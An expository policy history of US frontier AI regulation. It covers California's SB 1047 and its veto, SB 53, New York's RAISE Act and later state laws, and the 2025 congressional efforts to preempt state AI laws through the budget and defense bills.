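SB 1047 applied only to models larger than any that existed when Wiener introduced it. It covered those trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic), the same threshold that Biden's order used for its reporting rules. Wiener said that the largest models at the time had probably used about a tenth as many, and that a model over the threshold would cost more than $100 million to train.

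The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) reviewed an early version in April. Its central idea was the "hazardous capability", a model's ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause. The disasters were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model that committed what would be crimes if a person did them, and threats of similar severity. A developer's duties came in stages:

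1. Before training, the developer had to consider whether it could rule out a hazardous capability. If it claimed that it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury.
2. If it could not, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure that it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. It had to do all this before training began.
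3. After training, it had to run the tests. It could not release the model while there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause one of the disasters.
4. After release, it had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

California's attorney general could sue when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the model's deletion.

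The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to verify the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the attorney general. The bill created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance and review developers' certificates. It also directed the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

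A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could not comply with the first stage, because the bill made them certify a model's safety before training it, and they could not test a model until they had trained it. The committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which only required developers to determine *whether* they could guarantee a model's safety. Most developers probably could not, and they could still train the model once the safeguards were in place.

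The staff had the better reading, but they accepted another of the coalition's complaints. The bill also covered any model with similar performance on "commonly used" benchmarks, without saying who would decide which benchmarks those were. The staff thought this wording and several of the bill's uses of "reasonable" were too vague.

Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction". The staff answered that the industry's own leaders disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

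Some supporters wanted a stricter bill. The Future of Life Institute asked Wiener to drop the $500 million thresholds, because a developer could hardly estimate a model's potential damage in dollars from a preliminary test. It also wanted independent audits, which an Assembly committee added to the bill in June.

### How the bill changed on the way through

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. On June 5, Wiener wrote the $100 million cost into the bill's definition of a covered model, so that cheaper computing would not gradually bring small companies under the law. Amendments by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then made the bill clearer and in some ways stronger. They removed the exemption for developers who certified a model's safety before training, so that every covered developer had to follow the same steps, and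 required outside audits from 2028.

In June, Wiener also addressed a fear among people who work on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. The April version required a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it. Wiener limited the requirement to copies the developer controls.

The larger concessions came on August 15. Calvin described them for the sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

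- Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to an existing state agency.
- He removed the penalty of perjury.
- He replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A developer that had behaved as a sensible company would could then defend itself even if its model caused a disaster.
- He exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on modifying an existing model.
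- He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly.

Before August, SB 1047 would have required developers to send their safety protocols to the Frontier Model Division. With the division removed from the bill, an August amendment instead required them to publish the protocols, with redactions, and to give the attorney general the full versions on request. The publication requirement, added partly to replace an office that critics disliked, became the center of the law that Newsom signed a year later.

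The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate then approved the amended text 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Votes against the bill in the Senate thus rose from one to nine while Wiener was softening it. His concessions may have prevented further losses, but they did not calm the opposition, which had grown much larger over the summer.

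### The argument that the matter belonged to Congress

Some opponents said the bill would drive AI companies out of California or discourage open-source work. About 140 startup founders signed a letter making similar arguments, which the startup investor Y Combinator wrote, according to Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024). Apart from the concern about companies leaving California, these objections would also apply to a federal law with the same rules, because they are about the rules' effects.

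Others objected to a state making the rules at all. Within two weeks of the bill's introduction, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took this position in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024). In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work.

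OpenAI (2024) made the fullest case for leaving the rules to Washington in a letter to Wiener on August 21, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The company supported the bill's aim of making frontier models safe. But Kwon argued that the bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the expertise on those is in federal departments and intelligence agencies. If states competed with the federal government for the few people who understand both AI and weapons, he said, neither would have enough of them. He also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China, and that California would suffer as engineers and entrepreneurs left.

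Kwon left some subjects to the states, including bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the data centers and power plants that AI needs. Many supporters of preemption later proposed a similar division. But in 2024 OpenAI was asking California to stand aside voluntarily, and Kwon did not call for Congress to override state laws in the letter.

The point about expertise is serious, because a state attorney general's office does not normally employ specialists in biological weapons or see classified intelligence about them. Wiener's August amendments partly addressed this by adding experts on such weapons to the bill's oversight board, but a nine-member board is a poor substitute for a federal agency.

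Kwon was less convincing on what Washington was already doing. He wrote that members of Congress had presented a series of bills to regulate frontier models, and he named three that OpenAI supported. By his own descriptions, one would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, one would widen access to computing resources for research, and one would pay for AI education. None would set safety rules for developers. He also cited Biden's order and the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House, but companies could abandon the commitments, and the order lasted only five more months. Someone who agreed that frontier AI was a federal matter could still have asked what should happen if the federal government did nothing.

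California Democrats in Congress used the same argument. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener against the bill. On August 15 she and seven colleagues, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom urging him to veto it if it passed in its current form. OpenAI, in its own letter, called this a rare step for a state bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

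In another letter, the House Science Committee Democrats pointed to their record on AI, including a 2020 statute that led to a federal framework for managing AI risks. That framework is voluntary, so it did not impose requirements as SB 1047 would have. The letters show that Democrats, who controlled California, disagreed among themselves about who should regulate AI a year before Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws.

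The industry was also divided over the bill. Anthropic said it was good on balance, and Elon Musk praised it. According to the bill's sponsors, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, several other unions and 77 percent of California voters. Voters had little reason to know the details of a technical bill, so the 77 percent figure probably measures a general wish for AI safety rules more than support for this bill.

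### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it used a model's size and cost to decide who had to comply. Newsom (2024) wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even for the most basic tasks, and that it did not take into account whether AI was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

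The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had told the Senate in April that the bill was both too broad and too narrow, for much the same reason Newsom later gave. He may not have taken the argument from them, since it is an obvious objection to any size threshold. Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor could have raised these points while there was still time to amend it.

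Newsom's criticisms are consistent with each other, because a rule can cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. But they fit less well with the law he signed in 2025, which also selects developers by computing power, with the same 10^26 threshold, and by revenue. Either he had changed his mind or the size threshold had never been his decisive objection. The second law imposed much lighter duties, which may have made a crude threshold easier for him to accept.

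Industry pressure is another explanation for the veto. Olle said the veto demonstrated the "enduring power and influence" of rich technology companies. It followed a summer of lobbying and letters, which fits her view, but Newsom also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before it. If he was protecting the industry, he did so selectively, where frontier developers had the most at stake.

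Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI and the members of Congress wanted, but he rejected their main argument, that California should not regulate a technology with national security implications. On that point he agreed with Wiener. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it followed the evidence.

After the defeat, the bill's supporters kept their focus on California rather than turning to Washington. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, Wiener again blamed Congress for its "continuing paralysis" and said he looked forward to working with experts Newsom had asked for advice on AI safety. Calvin promised to keep campaigning in California.

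### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In June 2025, Newsom's experts recommended that the state require more openness from frontier developers, set up a system for reporting incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating major changes. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, while SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026.

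The two laws cover nearly the same companies. SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The final version of the RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. A startup with a very large model and little revenue would be exempt from most of the duties in both laws, but SB 1047 would have covered it.

Both laws require developers to put their safety policies in writing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the two with similar rules in China and the European Union. It explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take once a model passes a threshold. The dangers include help with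 weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. New York's law also requires developers to describe in detail how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

Leading AI companies were already writing such policies voluntarily, so the laws turn an industry practice into a legal duty. Complying takes little extra work, but the laws' effect is limited because each developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions. The state can penalize a company that breaks its published promises, but it has much less power over one that makes weak promises and keeps them. Publication does let researchers, journalists and legislators compare companies' promises.

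The deadlines for reporting incidents differ more. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York requires a report within 72 hours. New York's deadline is much stricter for most incidents, and a company that operates in both states will probably work to it. Neither state's rules are unusual internationally. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, asks for a report within two days when an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

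California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, and far below the penalties in SB 1047, which rose with the cost of the model. Under that bill, a developer that had spent $1 billion on a model, excluding labor, could have faced a $100 million fine for its first violation.

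Wiener gave up most of SB 1047's direct controls to get SB 53 passed. The new law drops the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, along with the requirements for a way to shut models down, safeguards before training begins and outside audits. It also drops the duties on companies that rent out computing power, and it does not let the state hold a developer to a standard of care that the developer did not choose, as SB 1047 would have. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute.

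New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way, but faster. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have set for a $100 million model. It covered developers based on how much they spent on training and had no revenue test.

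New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in its next session, and Hochul did so here. The agreement kept the original bill's 72-hour deadline but replaced the ban on risky deployments with a requirement, modeled on California's, to publish frameworks. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, giving New York the kind of specialized regulator that Wiener had dropped from SB 1047 to win votes. The legislature passed the amendments in 2026.

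Safety advocates won laws in the two states they most wanted, California and New York, on terms that the states' Democratic governors largely set. Companies must publish almost the same framework in both states, which weakened opponents' complaint about a patchwork of rules. The different deadlines still cause some extra work, and every further state that legislates could add more.

### The laws of 2026

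In 2026, legislators began to restore some of what the governors had removed. Illinois went beyond both earlier laws with SB 315, which requires annual audits. Without audits, the public mostly has to take a company's word that it is following its own framework, which is the main weakness of a system that relies on those frameworks. The Future of Life Institute made this argument about SB 1047 in 2024, when it told the California Senate that large technology companies should not grade their own homework.

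California legislators then considered who should check AI models. Audits are useful only if the auditors are competent, and few firms have experience testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to have state-supervised private bodies certify AI models. AB 1405 began the same year as a proposal for a state register of AI auditors. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had chaired the Assembly committee that added audits to SB 1047.

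| Bill | Date | Main duties or purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Safety protocols, testing, shutdown ability and outside audits for the largest models; no release at unreasonable risk | Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | In force January 1, 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in emergencies; whistleblower protection | Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 |
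| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Annual audits | Became law |
| California SB 813 | 2026 | Private certification of AI models, as first proposed | Became law |
| California AB 1405 | 2026 | State register of AI auditors, as first proposed | Became law |
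| Connecticut SB 5 | 2026 | Broader consumer protection | Became law despite an industry request for a veto |

Unlike the frontier laws, Connecticut's SB 5 is a broad consumer law. It is closer in purpose to Colorado's 2024 AI Act than to SB 53, and it affects many companies that will never train a frontier model. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had helped stop attempts at a broad AI law in 2024 and 2025 by making his opposition known, even though his own party controlled the legislature. Industry groups asked for a veto again in 2026, but Lamont did not veto the bill.

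## The two attempts in 2025 to block state AI laws through Congress

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In the spring they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November they tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up within weeks.

### From a "learning period" to a bill

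The idea of a moratorium came from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In January 2024 he warned in *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution* that bills in New York, California and elsewhere would impose heavy compliance costs on AI companies. He wanted Congress to limit what states and cities could regulate, but thought it "incapable of getting even basic things done" on technology. Scott Wiener had an equally low opinion of Congress, but concluded that states should regulate AI themselves.

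Thierer turned this complaint into a plan in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, which the R Street Institute published on May 29, 2024. Congress would pause new AI regulation for a "learning period" so that companies could experiment and policymakers could find out which problems needed rules. It would also preempt "confusing" state and local rules, and it would not create a general AI regulator, a licensing system or open-ended liability for algorithms. Existing civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply to AI, and states would keep authority over some traditional subjects, such as insurance and education.

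His main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred state and local taxes on internet access. Congress made that ban permanent in 2016, so a temporary ban on state action can last much longer than its original term.

The demand for preemption predates SB 1047. Thierer's January article appeared a few weeks before Wiener introduced the bill and cited other California proposals, including one on hiring software. By late May, Colorado had enacted its AI Act and SB 1047 was moving quickly through the California legislature, and Thierer cited both as reasons for a moratorium. He proposed the moratorium to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on June 4, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer, 2024). After California's legislature passed SB 1047, an article in The Washington Times (2024) called on Congress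 to preempt such bills, just as it had preempted internet taxes.

The campaign for preemption was about more than one bill, and it continued after Newsom's veto. The November 2024 elections gave Republicans the White House and both chambers of Congress. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) recommended the moratorium on April 3, 2025, to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky. The committee published its own version on a Sunday night in May. Thierer praised the text but said he had written none of it, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. His plan would also have restrained new federal regulation, while the committee's ban applied only to states and local governments.

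By then the idea had much more powerful supporters than a think tank. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it.

### Why the backers chose a budget bill

Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, seven short of the 60 they needed to end debate on an ordinary bill. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through reconciliation, a procedure from 1974 that restricts debate. Thierer called reconciliation the realistic route to preemption, if not the preferable one, in the R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. The 2025 budget bill also contained Trump's tax cuts, so a Republican who disliked the moratorium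 but could not get it removed would have had to vote against the tax cuts to oppose it.

The Byrd rule keeps general policy out of budget bills passed through reconciliation. Weil (2025) explained how it works in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*. Each provision must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A provision that doesn't affect the budget itself can stay if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does. Any senator can object to a provision, and if the presiding officer upholds the objection, overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority removes whatever she rejects.

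The parliamentarian had applied the rule strictly in 2021, when she rejected an increase in the federal minimum wage even though it would have changed what the government paid some of its own workers and spent on health programs. Weil argued that a ban on state AI laws had a much weaker connection to the federal budget than the wage increase did.

The Byrd rule also limited what the backers could offer in exchange for the ban. Federal safety requirements for AI developers would probably have failed the same test, because they would have little effect on the budget. Reconciliation therefore suited a ban on state rules but not a federal standard to replace them, and opponents made the lack of a replacement one of their main arguments.

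### The House's ten-year ban

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. The same section would have barred every state and local government, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws, but not enforced them until 2035.

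The definitions were very broad. Many credit scores, for example, would come from an automated decision system, which was defined as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision.

A state could still enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption, for example through quicker permits. The law also could not charge unreasonable fees or place a substantive requirement on AI systems, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law applied it equally to other technology that did the same job. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them.

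The House also exempted any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. According to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a committee spokesperson said this change followed talks with consumer protection groups and was meant to protect laws against child sexual abuse material. Read literally, the exemption would also have let a state keep almost any AI rule by making violations a crime.

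Supporters and critics disagreed about whether states could still apply general laws to AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at a House hearing that states could go on using consumer protection laws that did not single out AI. Weil found no support for this in the bill's text. The exception required that a law's main purpose be to help companies deploy AI, so a general law against fraud would not qualify. Obernolte's best defense is that such a law does not regulate AI and so needs no exception, but a court would have had to decide.

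The House text would clearly have made frontier safety laws unenforceable. The duties that California and New York placed on frontier developers later in 2025 apply only to AI companies, and the states enforce them with civil fines.

The committee approved the moratorium on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). Every Democrat opposed it, and the committee rejected an amendment by Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to remove it. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also tried to remove it in the Rules Committee and failed. On May 22 the House passed the whole budget bill by 215 votes to 214.

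At a hearing the day before, Obernolte argued that the moratorium would help small companies more than large ones. He also said that states had blocked a federal privacy law the year before because state legislators felt "a creative ownership" over their own versions, which is a reason for Congress to act before more states have AI laws to defend. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote an AI bill with Obernolte a year later, said that voters expected Congress to restrain technology companies, "not to give them blanket immunity".

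### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to get it past the Byrd rule. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the text he released on June 5. Cruz made the moratorium a condition of money from the BEAD broadband program instead of a direct ban. He added $500 million to the program and let states spend it on AI infrastructure. A state that enforced AI laws during the following ten years could not receive the money. Cruz left out the House's exception for criminal penalties.

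A grant condition is much closer to a budget matter than a nationwide ban is. Over the weekend of June 21, the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that the provision could stay in the reconciliation bill. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called the ruling a surprise.

The ruling did not settle how much money a state would lose. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, and his committee had told the parliamentarian the same, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. That averages about $10 million a state, which California or New York could easily turn down. The existing fund averages about $850 million a state. If the condition had covered that money too, few governors could have afforded to refuse it, and the supposedly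 optional program would have worked much like the House's ban.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it did cover both. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* (Cantwell), she explained that the text would let the Commerce Department take back broadband money already committed to states. The moratorium would then apply to that money when the department committed it again. New funds worth 1.2 percent of the program could therefore place a condition on all of it.

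Cruz published a revised text on June 25. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described the program as optional and said participating states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection. Cantwell replied that the revision still put the entire $42 billion at risk. The parliamentarian met with both senators that night, and on June 26 Cantwell told reporters that the parliamentarian had asked Cruz to rewrite the provision, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian had reopened her review.

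Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, agreed with Cantwell about the money. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, they thought a court would most likely apply the condition to the whole fund. They also found a less noticed problem, which was that the text declared that no state "may enforce" its AI laws, without limiting the penalty to a loss of funds. Courts have let companies sue under similar wording in a 1978 airline law, so an AI company could probably have asked a judge to block a state's law.

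Such lawsuits would have turned a condition on grants back into something like a ban. Arnold and Bullock argued that allowing them also broke the Byrd rule, because a private company's right to sue is not a term of a grant between the federal government and a state. They thought Cruz could fix both problems by amendment, but neither fix was in the text on the afternoon of June 30, when the Senate was already voting on amendments to the budget bill.

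### Who opposed the moratorium

State officials led much of the resistance, and many were Republicans. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, counted legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The attorneys general must have included members of both parties, since neither party holds 40 of those posts.

These officials had their own powers and funding to protect. Attorneys general would have lost the power to enforce laws already in effect, and governors risked losing broadband money. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a bipartisan body that represents the legislatures, wrote to Congress in May to express its "strong opposition". In the letter, quoted in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, it called the plan an infringement of state authority and a breach of the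 Byrd rule. The Republican governors wrote to their party's leaders in Congress, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, asking them to remove the provision.

More than 140 organizations, from universities to labor unions, signed an open letter against the House version, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*. The opponents Cantwell's office later listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* included the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. On June 18, Cantwell held an online discussion with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and their states' attorneys general. In the last days of June, her office published letters and statements signed by hundreds of groups and officials.

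Several Republican senators, including Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, publicly opposed the moratorium. Rand Paul of Kentucky considered it federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting. Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "terrible policy" and promised to do everything he could to remove it. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the budget bill in May but said she would vote against it if it came back with the moratorium.

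Blackburn wanted to keep Tennessee's law on AI voice imitation, and said in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive federal law. She did not object to preemption as such, so Cruz had some reason to think he could reach a deal with her.

Safety advocates took part, but press accounts of the defeat gave them little credit. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, condemned the moratorium in a statement to Route Fifty (*House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium*, 2025). He cited Washington's failure to act on earlier technologies and the harms AI was already causing, arguments that a children's charity or a union could just as easily have made. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, named consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, faith-based organizations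 and state officials as the opposition and did not mention AI safety groups.

The Institute for Law & AI's work on the Byrd rule may have mattered more than any public statement, because it concerned a weakness that could have led to the provision's removal without a vote. But Cantwell was making the same argument about broadband money, and Arnold and Bullock thought the parliamentarian might already have noticed the problem. News reports also cover little private lobbying, so safety groups may have done more than the coverage suggests. The public record shows only that safety groups belonged to a much larger coalition, most of whose members opposed the moratorium for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

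### The Cruz-Blackburn deal and its collapse

Cruz and Blackburn reached a compromise over the last weekend of June. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and kept the link to broadband money. States could enforce generally applicable laws, such as those on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. These laws could cover AI if they did so "without undue or disproportionate burden".

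| Version | Length | How it would restrain states | Laws that states could still enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Laws that mainly make AI easier to deploy; provisions with criminal penalties |
| Senate Commerce, June 5 | 10 years | Condition on BEAD money | Laws that mainly make AI easier to deploy |
| Cruz-Blackburn, June 29 | 5 years | Condition on BEAD money | Generally applicable laws, including on child safety and likeness, if they did not unduly burden AI |

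The last phrase undid much of the concession. A child safety law that requires an AI company to change its product places some burden on AI, and the company could have argued in court that the burden was undue. The exemption would have best protected laws that had little effect on AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI warned that the wording would produce lawsuits without protecting the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, disagreed, telling Reason that the wider exemption made those laws more likely to survive.

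The compromise offered safety advocates nothing, because a law on frontier developers is not generally applicable and none of the listed subjects covers catastrophic risk. If the deal had held and satisfied the other opponents, states would have kept some power to protect musicians and children from AI but lost the power to require safety frameworks.

The Blackburn-Cruz compromise did not satisfy critics. Cantwell called the amendment "Section 230 on steroids" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, referring to the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. She argued that it would still let the commerce secretary make states choose between accepting the moratorium and losing their broadband funds. The industry group TechNet supported the compromise, and Cruz told the Senate that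 Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

Blackburn abandoned the deal late on June 30, less than 24 hours after agreeing to it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She said the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On the Senate floor, she listed bills on AI and online privacy that Congress had failed to pass, and said the states had acted instead.

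Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already proposed an amendment to remove the provision. Blackburn and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, now joined them. Early on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. The Senate then passed the budget bill without the moratorium, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a 50-50 tie, and Trump signed it on July 4.

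### What the vote measured

Taken at face value, the vote means that nearly every senator opposed the moratorium. Bloomberg Government wrote of "overwhelming opposition", and Cantwell said that the Senate had come together to protect state consumer laws. The range of opponents outside the Senate fits this reading. Senators often vote for causes they expect to lose, so if many had cared strongly about preemption, more than one would probably have voted to keep the moratorium.

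But Cruz, the moratorium's author and leading champion, was one of the 99 senators who voted to remove it. He had urged the rest of the chamber to do the same, and blamed "outside interests" for the failure of the deal. After Blackburn changed sides, Republicans who agreed with Cruz had little to gain by voting no. They would have lost anyway, and a future opponent could have run an advertisement accusing them of protecting technology companies from child safety laws.

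The real division was probably much closer. According to Andrews, four Republican senators had spoken out against the moratorium from the start. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted with them, there were 51 votes to strike it, a bare majority. Collins's support for the amendment suggests a fifth Republican opponent, and others may have kept quiet. Inside Global Tech had predicted a week earlier that Democrats and "a few Republicans" could defeat the provision. Cruz also spent a weekend making concessions to one senator, which suggests he thought the count was close.

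Votes in the House also suggest support for the moratorium. Pallone and Rivas tried to remove it in committees that Republicans controlled. Members could vote for removal without opposing Trump's tax cuts, but both attempts failed. The 215 House votes for the final bill are weaker evidence of support, because the bill was a huge package of taxes and spending. Greene, for example, voted for the bill but later opposed the moratorium.

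The moratorium probably had the support of most Republican senators and fell a few votes short of a majority. The Senate never held a vote that would confirm this, and some quiet supporters may have just been following Cruz or the White House. The 99 votes show that support was too weak to survive the loss of one negotiating partner. Without her, the moratorium's sponsor chose not to force a vote that would have revealed each senator's position.

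The result is even weaker evidence of senators' views on preemption in general. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy before it restrained the states. Cantwell said the vote left time to write "a new federal framework" for AI. Both could oppose a moratorium and still support a later federal standard that overrode some state laws.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

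The backers planned to keep trying after the vote. Guthrie said that they were "still gonna work it" and hoped to get preemption eventually. Cruz called the proposal "not at all dead", according to MLex's *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*. On September 18, Thierer testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee and urged Congress to act promptly (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads*). The hearing was titled as a choice between a nationwide strategy and "Californication". Newsom signed SB 53 eleven days after the hearing.

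In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy bill that Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s. Trump endorsed the idea on his social media site shortly before Thanksgiving. He asked for one federal standard instead of dozens of state laws so that the United States would stay ahead of China, as Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) reported. In the spring, backers had asked for a pause on state laws. Trump was now promising a federal standard to replace them, although Congress had not agreed on what it would contain.

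The Byrd rule, one of the problems with using reconciliation, does not apply to the defense bill, so Congress could have included real federal rules on AI while preempting state ones. But the bill was subject to the Senate's 60-vote rule, so Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats even if none of their own members defected, and Cruz had failed to secure a simple majority in June.

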